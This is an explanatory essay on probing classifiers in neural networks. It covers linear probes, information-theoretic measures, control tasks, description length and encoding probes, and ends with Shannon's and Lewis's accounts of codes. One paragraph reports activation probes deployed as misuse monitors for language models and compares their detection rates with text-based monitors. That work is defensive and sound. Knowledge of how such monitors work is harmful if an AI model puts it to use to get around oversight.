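# Do probing classifiers reveal what neural networks represent? Decoding, use and shared encoding conventions

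## Probes and the four claims made from them

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small model that researchers train to recover some property of an input from the internal activity of a neural network. The property might be the grammatical class of a word, the number of a sentence's subject (singular or plural) or the harmfulness of a request. Training the probe does not change the network. If the probe then predicts the property well for new inputs, researchers conclude that the network's internal activity contains information about it. They have used this kind of result as evidence for four increasingly strong claims: that the information is present in the network, that a simple model could extract it, that the network uses it, and that the network represents the property. Much of the literature on probing is a debate over which of these claims the results support.

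### The procedure

A neural network computes its output in a sequence of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes a new list to the next layer. This new list is the layer's activation for that input. A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer then computes one activation per token. BERT, a Google language model that researchers have probed extensively, has 12 layers in its basic version, and each activation is a list of 768 numbers. Training adjusted the weights until BERT could fill in words missing from sentences, and no engineer decided what any of the 768 numbers should mean.

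Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, tested whether BERT's activations carry grammatical number, using a dataset of Wikipedia sentences that marks the subject and the verb and gives the number of each. The experimenter first freezes the network's weights. She then runs the sentences through the network and records the activation at one layer and one position, such as the sixth layer at the subject noun. She labels each activation singular or plural, using labels that come from outside the network. She trains a classifier to predict the label from the activation on one part of this collection and measures its accuracy on a held-out part. The collection need not be large. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, trained their probes on balanced samples of 4,000 activations.

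A probe's accuracy means little without a comparison. Belinkov (2022), in *Probing Classifiers*, asks whether a score of 87.8 would be high or low. The easiest baseline to beat is guessing the most common label every time. A harder one is the same probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights, which can do surprisingly well. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, probed an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits and found that its random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Some researchers also scramble the labels to see how much a probe can memorise. Human performance, or a model trained directly on the labelling task, can serve as a ceiling. The result for grammatical number was very clear, since a linear probe given the activation of a noun or verb from any layer of BERT left almost no uncertainty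 about the word's number.

### The linear probe

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation and compares it with a threshold. For two labels the formula is

p(plural) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation and w is a list of weights of the same length. The product w · h multiplies each number in h by the matching weight and adds up the results. The bias b is a single number that shifts the threshold, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts the score w · h + b into a probability between 0 and 1. The probe predicts "plural" when the score is above zero. Training chooses w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. A probe on BERT has 769 learned numbers, compared with more than a hundred million in BERT itself. Researchers also use nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks that can detect more complicated patterns.

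An invented network with only two numbers per activation illustrates the calculation. The probe is trained on four nouns and tested on four others. Training gives it the weights w = (1, −1) and the bias b = 0, so its score is the first number minus the second.

| Noun | Set | Activation | Score | p(plural) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| boys | training | (3, 1) | 2 | 0.88 | plural |
| keys | training | (5, 4) | 1 | 0.73 | plural |
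| boy | training | (1, 2) | −1 | 0.27 | singular |
| key | training | (4, 5) | −1 | 0.27 | singular |
| dogs | test | (6, 3) | 3 | 0.95 | plural |
| cars | test | (2, 1) | 1 | 0.73 | plural |
| dog | test | (2, 4) | −2 | 0.12 | singular |
| car | test | (4, 3) | 1 | 0.73 | plural (wrong) |

The probe gets three of the four test nouns right, where always guessing "singular" would get two. Grammatical number is given by the difference between the two values, and neither value is enough by itself, even on the training nouns. The first value is 3 and 5 for the plurals but 1 and 4 for the singulars, so no cut-off separates the two groups, and the second value fails in the same way.

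### Directions in activation space

An activation of two numbers is a point on a graph, and an activation of 768 numbers is a point in a space with 768 dimensions, called the activation space. A direction in that space specifies how far to move along each axis. The weights of a linear probe give one such direction. In the example, w = (1, −1) means one step to the right for every step down. Moving "boy" two such steps from (1, 2) takes it to (3, 0) and raises its score from −1 to 3, so the probe now classifies it as plural. Moving along (1, 1) doesn't change the score. Three steps that way take "boy" to (4, 5), where "key" lies, and its score is still −1.

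More than one direction can separate the same data. A common alternative to training a probe is to subtract the average activation of one group from that of the other. For the four training nouns this gives (1.5, −1), which is about eleven degrees away from the probe's weights and, with a suitable threshold, also separates the nouns perfectly. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes both methods as standard ways of extracting a direction for a concept. It distinguishes between measuring how strongly the concept is present in an activation, by computing how far the activation lies along the direction, and pushing the activation along the direction to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

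The linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture that networks encode the concepts people care about in this form, as directions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates it with a direction for "furriness". An activation that lies far along it is one in which the network has encoded the input as very furry, and pictures of cats cluster together because they lie far along this direction and many others that cats share. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, separate a strong version from a weak one. On the strong version, an activation is approximately a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by the strength of its concept in the input:

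h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each φ is a direction and each α a strength. The weak version holds only that some concepts have such directions. The success of linear probes across many models and concepts supports the weak version. There are good counterexamples to the strong one, among them features that spread over several interacting subspaces, and Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) goes further and describes it as a family of hypotheses, which differ in what they count as the same representation. One might, for instance, treat two sets of activations as equivalent if a rotation turns one into the other, or allow any linear transformation.

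Even if a concept has a direction, that direction may differ between contexts. Karlekar and colleagues tested directions for grammatical number on plain subjects ("The grandfather") and on subjects with a relative clause ("The grandfather that the father visits"). A direction learned in one context often fails in another, so their method splits each direction into a part shared by both kinds of sentence and a part specific to one.

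### Where the method came from

Neuroscientists were training classifiers on brain activity before computer scientists applied the method to neural networks. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, trace the idea to work such as that of Cox and Savoy, who in 2003 classified patterns of activity in the human visual cortex from brain scans. In language research, Belinkov dates the first studies to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represented words in models of the time. A year later, Shi, Padhi and Knight studied what a translation network had learned about syntax without having any built in.

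Alain and Bengio worked on images and called their classifiers "probes", comparing them to thermometers that take the temperature at many places at once without disturbing what they measure. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs by what they show, a linear probe on the raw pixels got 99% of the test images wrong. The error was 94% after the first block of layers and kept falling, almost without interruption, to 31% after the last. Training had pushed only the final layer to make the categories linearly separable, so the steady improvement across earlier layers was a by-product. Alain and Bengio also pointed out that a probe's labels need not be the ones the network was trained on. Researchers can therefore test whether any layer holds information about any factor they have labels for, and most have used probes this way since.

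By 2026, probes served both as research instruments and as safety monitors. Monitoring with a probe takes little extra computation because it works on activations the network has already computed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its findings informed the probes Google DeepMind has deployed in Gemini to detect misuse. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to check a language model's activations at every token. The probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in their test, while a second language model that monitored the text caught 72.7%.

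### What a successful probe is said to show

Researchers have described successful probes in terms of the "quality", "readability" or "extractability" of information, and Belinkov complains that they often use such terms without defining them. It is easy to slip from one term to another. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers describes the usual way of speaking, which moves from information to representation. If a classifier for cats performs very well, the units' activity appears to carry information about cats, and people say that the units represent the feature *cat*.

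In "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies", the verb "goes" has to agree in number with "boy", not with the nearer noun "keys". According to *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018), a language model therefore has to detect the subject's number, retain it across the words in between, and match it to the right verb. Suppose a linear probe on BERT's activations at the verb's position predicts the subject's number correctly for 98% of new sentences, where guessing would get 50%.

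**The information is present.** This is the claim that the activation and the subject's number are statistically related, so knowing the activation improves predictions of the number. The prediction may take any amount of computation. Ivanova and colleagues call this predictability and note that a researcher interested only in predictability can use as powerful a probe as she likes.

**A limited reader could extract it.** A property is decodable if a specified kind of reader, here a linear probe, can extract it from the activations better than a specified baseline. Information can be present without being decodable by that reader. Suppose that the activations for plural subjects were (0, 0) and (1, 1), and those for singular subjects were (0, 1) and (1, 0). The activation would then determine whether the subject is singular or plural, but a linear probe, which compares a weighted sum to a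 threshold, could not classify all four correctly. Decodability is enough for some purposes. As Barez and colleagues remark, a safety filter has to flag dangerous requests, and it can do so without explaining how the network works.

**The network uses it.** A network uses information when changing that information in its activations changes what it goes on to compute. If the next layer of the two-number network takes in only the sum of the two numbers, movement along (1, −1) doesn't affect it, because the sum stays the same. The probe could still separate singular from plural, but removing the difference between them wouldn't change the network's output. Lasri and colleagues call such an encoding spurious, in contrast to the functional encoding a model relies on for its predictions, and they treat extractability as necessary but not sufficient for use. Use depends on what the rest of the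 network can extract, which may include things that a linear probe cannot. To find out whether BERT uses the subject's number, researchers alter the activation and see whether the verb changes.

**The network represents the property.** In machine learning, "representation" is often just another word for an activation, and in that sense every network represents something. Here the claim is that the activation stands for the number of the subject. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, draws three criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science: the activations carry information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and an activation can, at least in principle, misrepresent the property. Harding gives the example of a model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. We might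 explain the error by saying that the model took "waltzes" for a verb, but this explanation makes sense only if some state of the model can misrepresent the word.

To judge whether an activation is wrong, we need to know what it represents as well as that the network uses it. Suppose that for "The boy that holds the keys" the activation falls on the plural side and BERT chooses "go". If the activation represents the number of the subject, it is wrong, because "boy" is singular. If it represents the number of the most recent noun, it is correct, because "keys" is plural, and the error comes from later layers that apply it to the verb. When the two nouns have the same number, or the sentence has only one noun, both readings fit every probe score and every effect of altering the activation equally well. To say that BERT represents the number of the subject is to choose the first reading.

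## Information that is present and information that can be read

The weakest claim researchers make from a successful probe is that an activation contains information about a property. Information theory defines this claim exactly, and by that definition it is true of almost any layer in almost any network, including networks that have learned nothing. Since 2019, researchers have therefore looked for more informative claims, mostly by limiting what a probe may do with the activation.

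### Mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. For a property T that takes each value t with probability p(t), the entropy is

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

If half the subjects in a collection of sentences are singular and half are plural, the entropy of grammatical number is 1 bit. If nine in ten are singular it is only 0.47 bits, because guessing "singular" will usually be right. The conditional entropy H(T | R) is the uncertainty about T that remains, on average, for someone who knows the activation R. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

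I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

It is zero when knowing the activation doesn't help at all, and it equals H(T) when the activation settles the matter completely.

This definition assumes a reader who knows the true probability of every label given every activation. Nobody has those probabilities, so researchers substitute a probe's. The probe's cross-entropy, H_q(T | R), is the average of −log₂ q over the test examples, where q is the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. Apart from sampling error it is never lower than the true conditional entropy, which means that every probe supplies a lower bound on the mutual information:

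I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

A better probe gives a higher bound on mutual information, so Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, concluded that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex it is. Researchers had usually been advised to use simple probes, out of worry that a complex one would learn the task by itself instead of finding something in the network. Pimentel and colleagues replied that there is no difference between learning the task and finding something in the network if the goal is to measure mutual information.

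### Why the information is almost always present

The data-processing inequality is a theorem about computing on data. For any function c,

I(T; R) ≥ I(T; c(R))

A layer's activations are a function of the input sentence S. Processing S cannot add information about T, so the activations hold at most as much of it as S does.

Suppose also that no two sentences produce the same activations. Some function then leads from the activations back to the sentence, even if nobody knows how to compute it, and the inequality applies to that function too. For BERT this gives

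I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S)

The two ends of the chain are equal, so the middle must equal them too. BERT's activations therefore contain exactly as much information about the subject's number as the sentence does, which we knew before training any probe. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about BERT.

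They assumed that different sentences never share an activation, and argued that a coincidence was vanishingly unlikely because there are only countably many sentences but a continuum of possible activations. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) have since proved a version of this assumption for decoder-only transformers such as GPT-2, in which the activation at each position depends only on the text up to that point. With probability one over the random starting weights, any two different prompts give different activations at the last token, and training preserves this. Nikolaou and colleagues also found no collisions in billions of tests on six language models.

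The theorem doesn't cover BERT, which reads text in both directions, and collisions remain possible if engineers round the numbers coarsely. As *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains, the operations inside a transformer map some different lists of numbers to the same result. Language models are invertible only for the inputs they can actually receive, which are sequences of tokens.

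Nikolaou and colleagues also proved their result for randomly initialized networks. An untrained network therefore preserves all the information about grammar that its input contains, just as a trained one does. Showing that this information is present doesn't show that a network has learned anything about grammar.

Neuroscientists know this problem as "decoding from the retina". Ivanova and colleagues explain that if each stage of processing depends only on the stage before it, then some decoder can extract from an early stage anything that can be extracted from a late one. Objects that can be decoded from the visual cortex can therefore, in principle, be decoded from the retina's light-sensitive cells, but this doesn't show that the retina recognises objects.

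Extracting the information can still be hard. Nikolaou and colleagues recover a prompt by trying candidate tokens for the first position until one reproduces the recorded activation, then repeating this for each later position. This requires a copy of the network and the activations at every position. The final activation by itself also determines the prompt, but they left recovering the prompt from it to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise describes the problem as having one correct answer that is hard to compute efficiently.

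Pimentel and colleagues also ran into this difficulty in their experiments. They compared a multilingual version of BERT with fastText word embeddings, which ignore context, and tested how well each predicted parts of speech in eleven languages. For each measurement they trained 50 probes and kept the best. In English, the tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits, and the probe left 0.23 bits of uncertainty with BERT and 0.39 with fastText. In Turkish, it left 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. BERT did better in only five of the eleven languages. BERT's activations cannot contain less information than the fastText embeddings, because each activation determines which word it belongs to, and the word determines the fastText embedding. The probes had failed to extract everything from BERT with the training data available. For grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context,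 BERT did better in all eleven languages, but by at most 12% of the entropy. Pimentel and colleagues recommended studying "ease of extraction" instead of information or probe size, and they left open how to define it.

### One bit that a linear probe cannot read

The four activations that no linear probe could classify correctly, (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0), are an example of the exclusive-or function. Each activation is a pair of numbers, a and b, and the property T is whether they differ. We assume that a and b are independent and that each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. For example, if a records whether a sentence's subject is plural and b records whether its verb is plural, then T is whether the subject and verb disagree.

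The two numbers differ in half of the activations, so H(T) is 1 bit. The values of a and b determine T, so H(T | R) is zero and the mutual information between R and T is 1 bit. Neither number alone carries any information about T, because whatever value one takes, the other is equally likely to match it or not.

| Activation (a, b) | T | Linear score: a + b − 0.5 | Two-layer score |
|---|---|---|---|
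| (0, 0) | same | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| (0, 1) | differ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | differ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | same | 1.5 (wrong) | −0.5 |

The linear probe in the table predicts "differ" when its score is positive and gets three of the four cases right, or 75%. No linear probe can do better. To get all four right, a score w₁a + w₂b + c would have to be negative at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and positive at (0, 1) and (1, 0). But the scores in each pair add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, so this sum would have to be both negative and positive, which is impossible.

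A two-layer probe gets 100%. Its first layer computes two intermediate values, max(0, a + b) and max(0, a + b − 1). Its second layer subtracts twice the second value from the first and compares the result with 0.5. When both numbers are 1, the intermediate values are 2 and 1, so the result is 0, the same as when both numbers are 0.

The two-layer probe may have found T in the activation, or it may have found a and b and computed T itself. Mutual information does not distinguish these cases, because the bit is present either way. The difference matters to someone who wants to know what the network has computed, because in the second case the network may never have compared the two numbers.

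### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to the reader's computing resources. They give the example of intercepted messages in code. According to standard information theory, the encrypted messages carry as much information about the enemy's plans as the decrypted ones, because someone with unlimited computation could decrypt them. But they are useless to anyone with ordinary resources.

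The definition begins with a set V of permitted readers, such as all linear probes. Each reader assigns probabilities to the values of T. H_V(T | R) is the lowest cross-entropy that readers in V can reach using the activation, and H_V(T) is the lowest they can reach while ignoring it. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

If V contains every possible function, usable information is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions, it amounts to R², the share of the variance that a regression explains. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase with processing. Decrypting a message makes it more useful to a human reader, and a layer can make a property more usable to a linear probe. This is how Alain and Bengio's linear probes could improve from layer to layer in an image classifier while the mutual information could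 only stay the same or fall. Xu and colleagues also proved that usable information can be estimated reliably from a limited sample when V is not too complex, whereas mutual information is hard to estimate for long lists of numbers.

For the exclusive-or example, the amount of usable information depends on the readers:

| Permitted readers | Highest possible accuracy | Usable information |
|---|---|---|
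| Linear probes that convert the score into a probability with σ | 75% | 0 bits |
| A threshold on a weighted sum, with one fixed probability for each side | 75% | 0.31 bits |
| Two-layer networks | 100% | 1 bit |

The zero is consistent with an accuracy of 75% because a linear probe that classifies three of the four cases correctly gives its highest score to the case it gets wrong, so it is most confident where it is mistaken. The linear probe with the lowest cross-entropy has weights of zero and assigns every case a probability of one half. Ordinary training would lead to this probe. Even the choice between two ways of turning the same weighted sum into a probability changes the result. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) states more generally that an activation can have high mutual information with a property but low usable information if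 it encodes the property in a highly nonlinear form.

The definition therefore makes the claim precise but leaves the choice of V to the researcher. Most researchers choose linear probes. One justification is that later layers read activations in roughly this way, but that is a claim about the network and needs its own evidence. Another is that a simple probe can compute little on its own. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) gives this second reason and adds that in preliminary experiments nonlinear probes raised the accuracy without changing the conclusions. The conclusions will not always stay the same. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a nonlinear probe has recovered syntactic structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages, so the structure may still be present when a linear probe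 fails to find it.

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, used a mathematical argument to narrow the choice of probes. Stretching, rotating or shifting the activations in a network's last layer doesn't change its outputs if the output weights are adjusted to compensate. A reasonable set of probes should therefore work equally well before and after such a change. Lee and Kondor also required the set to be shallow, meaning that every probe in it can be described by a fixed, finite number of adjustable coefficients. They proved that probe scores meeting both conditions must be polynomials up to some fixed degree. Degree 1 gives linear probes. Degree 2 adds products of pairs of numbers, which is enough to compute exclusive-or, because when a and b are each 0 or 1, a + b − 2ab is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. In their experiments on a task that involved agreement between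 tokens, a simple degree-2 probe beat linear ones by 17 to 20 percentage points in AUROC, a standard measure of how well a classifier ranks cases. The argument doesn't favor degree 1, so researchers still have to choose the degree.

### Control tasks

Simple probes can memorise too. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, roughly in proportion to how common the tags are, and used that tag for every occurrence of the word. "Dog", for example, might always be tagged as a preposition. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

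Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model from 2018 that transformers such as BERT soon replaced. These are their results for its first contextual layer:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes were about equally accurate on the real tags. The large nonlinear probe was almost as good at learning arbitrary tags, so its 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo had organised words by part of speech. Using a much smaller hidden layer improved selectivity, but dropout, the usual way to keep probes simple by randomly disabling parts of them during training, had little effect.

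Control tasks can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe for part-of-speech tagging was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The higher accuracy could mean that the first layer represents parts of speech better, but Hewitt and Liang offered another explanation. The first layer is closer to the input, which makes individual words easier to identify, and a probe can use the word to guess the tag.

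Pimentel and colleagues objected that maximising selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising is a large part of knowing a language. A speaker has to memorise that "dog" is a noun, for example. They also pointed out that the random control task is too easy in one respect, because it removes ambiguity. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so a lookup table with no learned weights is the ideal solution.

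*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a further problem with control tasks. Its probe reached 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those compared, but other tests in the same paper had indicated the opposite. A random tag depends only on the word's identity, which the activations contain, so success on the control task depends on both the network and the probe, as it does on the real task. The reasoning behind control tasks attributes that success to the probe alone, because it assumes that the network cannot already contain the random labels.

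Hewitt and Liang did not treat selectivity as decisive either. When the task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with a hidden layer was more accurate than a simpler one (92.3% against 89.0%), but it was even more accurate on random labels (93.0%). They suggested that the simpler probe might be unable to extract some information about sentence structure, and that a researcher might reasonably accept lower selectivity to get it. Their method doesn't determine how much selectivity to give up for a given gain in accuracy.

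The researcher must also decide which shortcut to control for. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method to two more recent models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes predict whether a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed when "patched", or copied, into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives all states at the same position a single random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 probes in the main results beat the shuffled version, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. This rules out position as the whole explanation, but other shortcuts would need other controls. Barez and colleagues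 therefore go too far when they take high selectivity to indicate that an activation genuinely encodes the property. A probe that relies on a correlated property rather than memorised words would also be highly selective.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, kept the powerful probes and charged for their complexity. They imagine that Alice has a set of activations with their labels, while Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, a label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits. A label that the probe predicts with 99% confidence costs about 0.014 bits, and one that it considers a coin toss costs 1 bit. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so Alice must convey that too:

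description length = bits for the probe + Σ −log₂ p(label | activation)

Voita and Titov measured this in two ways. In the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights, using less precision for weights that matter less. In the online code, she sends the first 0.1% of the labels without using a probe, and both sides then train identical probes on those labels. She uses this probe to compress the next block, both sides retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat this until all the labels have been sent. Because both sides train identical probes, she never has to send the weights. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the activations, the probe learns it early and the remaining labels take few bits to send.

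They used Hewitt and Liang's data, with ELMo and a probe that had two hidden layers. On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents words without their context, accuracy was misleading, because the probe got 93.7% on real tags and 96.3% on random ones. Description lengths were shorter for the real tags, as expected, at 163 kilobits against 267 with the variational code and 173 against 302 with the online code. The variational method also removes unneeded parts of the probe. It reduced the two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 33 and 49 for the real tags, but only to 214 and 137 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy on this layer was higher for the random tags in eight, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

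This method gives a sensible result for the exclusive-or example. The rule "the two numbers differ" needs only a tiny two-layer network. With thousands of labels, the bits needed to describe that network add very little per label, so almost the full bit per label counts as extractable. Random tags for thousands of words follow no short rule, so Alice must encode each one separately. Researchers no longer have to limit the size of the probe by hand.

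The code length depends on what Alice and Bob agree on in advance. For the variational code, they must agree on the type of probe and a prior distribution over its weights. For the online code, they must agree on the type of probe, the training algorithm, the random seeds and the block sizes. Voita and Titov found, though, that their results changed little between the codes and settings they tried. The more labels Alice sends, the less the probe adds to the code length per label, so with unlimited data and sufficiently flexible probes the measure would return to mutual information.

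### Predicting activations from features

All these methods predict a property from the activations. A probe can also predict the activations from a set of properties, and neuroscientists call such a model an encoder. According to Ivanova and colleagues, the first approach tests whether a feature can be predicted from the activations, regardless of what else they contain, while the second measures how much of the variation in the activations the feature explains.

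A linear probe can decode a property perfectly even when that property accounts for very little of the variance in the activations. Suppose one coordinate of an activation is +1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, and another is +10 or −10 depending on the topic of the sentence, with all combinations equally common. A linear probe decodes grammatical number perfectly, but grammatical number accounts for only 1/101 of the two coordinates' combined variance. Topic accounts for the rest.

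Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, used encoding probes on wav2vec2, a neural network for speech. Ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy at the best layer, and individual speech sounds with 70.3%. These percentages don't show which matters more in the activations, because the tasks differ in difficulty and in the number of possible answers. The researchers therefore trained a linear regression to reconstruct the activations from five sets of features: acoustic measurements, speech sounds, speaker identity, syntax and word meaning. They then left out one set at a time and measured how much more of the variance went unexplained. The increase was larger without the acoustic features or the speech sounds than without speaker identity, even though the ordinary probes had identified the speaker more accurately.

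The contrast was greatest in a version of the network trained further to identify speakers. In its top layers, speaker identity accounted for nearly all the variance the regression could explain, and speech sounds accounted for almost none. An ordinary probe could still decode speech sounds from those layers well above the baseline.

Encoding probes can also separate correlated features. Many words almost always belong to the same part of speech, so a probe for parts of speech may be detecting individual words. Shen and colleagues found that removing the syntactic features while keeping the word features made the reconstruction worse, in BERT and in the speech networks. Syntax therefore contributes something to the activations beyond what those word features capture.

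Comparisons between different features are less reliable. Word features contributed more than syntactic ones, but the researchers had described each word with 100 numbers, and a longer description can explain more variance regardless of what it describes. When they compressed the word features to 25 numbers, the contribution fell to about 57% of its original size. They consider it safer to compare the same feature across different networks. Ivanova and colleagues had given an extreme example of the problem: a list of every letter in a sentence would almost certainly predict activations better than syntactic labels do, without explaining anything about the network.

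Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, used the reverse direction to test linear probes. Linear decoding is easy from a random network with wide enough layers, because many random combinations of the input can be added up to approximate almost any smooth function of it. In a simulation with two hidden variables, a random network about 100 units wide already allowed nearly perfect linear decoding. They then used drawings of people and animals in known positions to compare DINOv3, an image network, with an untrained copy. A linear probe recovered the positions with an R² of 0.88 from the trained network, and up to 0.66 from the untrained one when they tuned the regression. Training made a much larger difference in the reverse direction, where the positions explained 18% of the variance in the trained network's activations and 2% in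 the untrained one's.

From the small to the large version of DINOv3, the R² for decoding positions rose from 0.855 to 0.914, while the share of the network's variance that positions accounted for fell from 26% to 17%. A larger network can represent more properties besides the ones a researcher is looking for. The reverse measure also has a weakness, because its result depends on the numerical format the researcher chooses for the properties. In two of six comparisons on standard image collections, changing that format reversed the order of the trained and untrained networks.

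## Codes that rest on a shared convention

In Voita and Titov's method, Alice and Bob must agree on a type of probe and a training procedure before she sends him any labels. Without that agreement, Bob could not decode her bits. One view of codes holds more generally that a signal encodes a message only relative to a mapping that the sender and receiver share. This view raises a problem for probing, because a probe isn't given the network's mapping, and it isn't obvious that the network has one.

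### One signal, several messages

Dot-dash-dot stands for R in International Morse code, but it stood for F in the older version that American railway telegraphers used. The two versions agree on most letters, but if an operator using the newer one sent "car", an operator using the older one would write down "jaf". Both would have followed their own code tables correctly, and no one could tell from the clicks alone which table was the right one.

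Computer files are ambiguous in the same way. The sixteen bits 01001000 01101001 make up two bytes, with the values 72 and 105. What they encode depends on the program that opens them:

| Program | Result |
|---|---|
| Text editor | The word "Hi" |
| Image viewer (greyscale) | Two dark grey pixels, at 28% and 41% of full brightness |
| Audio player (8-bit sound) | Two moments of a sound wave, 56 and 23 steps below its midpoint |
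| Program expecting one 16-bit number | 18,537, or 26,952 if it takes the bytes in the opposite order |

The same longer file may open as a photograph in one program and play as a burst of noise in another. To prevent this, most file formats start with a few bytes that identify the format. Every PNG image, for example, begins with a byte of value 137 and the letters "PNG". But these bytes only help if the program's author already knew what they mean.

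### Shannon's model of communication

Claude Shannon founded the mathematical theory of communication in 1948. *The relevance of communication theory for theories of representation* (Mann 2023) illustrates the five parts of his model with coin tosses. A source produces a string of symbols, such as HTH for three tosses. An encoder turns the string into a signal using the code H → 1, T → 0, which gives 101. The signal travels through a channel, where noise may alter it. A decoder then translates the received signal into heads and tails, producing the target string. If noise changed the last digit to 0, the decoder would produce HTT, with one of the three results wrong.

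The encoder never sends the code itself through the channel. The model assumes that the encoder and decoder use the same code from the start, because an engineer designed them to work together. A decoder built for the opposite code would turn 101 into THT and get every toss wrong, even without noise.

Shannon's theorems concern how efficient and how reliable a code can be. Morse code saves time by giving the most common English letter, E, the shortest signal, a single dot, and giving rare letters such as Q and Z long ones. Shannon proved that no code can use fewer binary digits per symbol, on average, than the entropy of the source. But if an engineer swaps the 0s and 1s in a code, the new code is exactly as efficient. The theory gives no reason to prefer either code, so someone has to choose one, and the sender and receiver both have to use it.

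Shannon also wrote that the meaning of messages is irrelevant to the engineering problem. Philosophers such as Fred Dretske and Daniel Dennett took this to show that communication theory has nothing to do with what signals are about. Mann argues that they misread Shannon, whose remark concerned the source strings. A telegraph operator can send a love letter or gibberish by the same method, but each signal must still stand for a particular source string, or the decoder could not reproduce it. On Mann's account, the encoding scheme determines what a signal stands for, and a statistical correlation between signals and strings is not enough.

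Part of Mann's evidence is that engineers routinely speak of codes as "representing" or "describing" their sources, though he accepts that a sceptic could explain this usage without supposing that signals have content. He also considers the objection that encoding merely exchanges one set of symbols for another, which cannot give the new symbols a meaning. He agrees that the exchange alone can't do this, but replies that the signals have meaning because the encoder produces them for a decoder that someone designed to use them for a common purpose.

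### Lewis's signalling game

An engineer can choose a code for both sender and receiver. The philosopher David Lewis wanted to know how words could get their meanings by convention when people seem to need words to agree on anything. In *Convention* (1969), he counted a regularity in a group's behaviour as a convention when everyone follows it, expects the others to follow it, and prefers to follow it provided that the others do. There must also be another regularity that would have served as well if everyone had followed it, and all of this must be common knowledge in the group. Driving on the right in the United States is a convention, while eating and sleeping, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, are regularities that everybody follows but not conventions.

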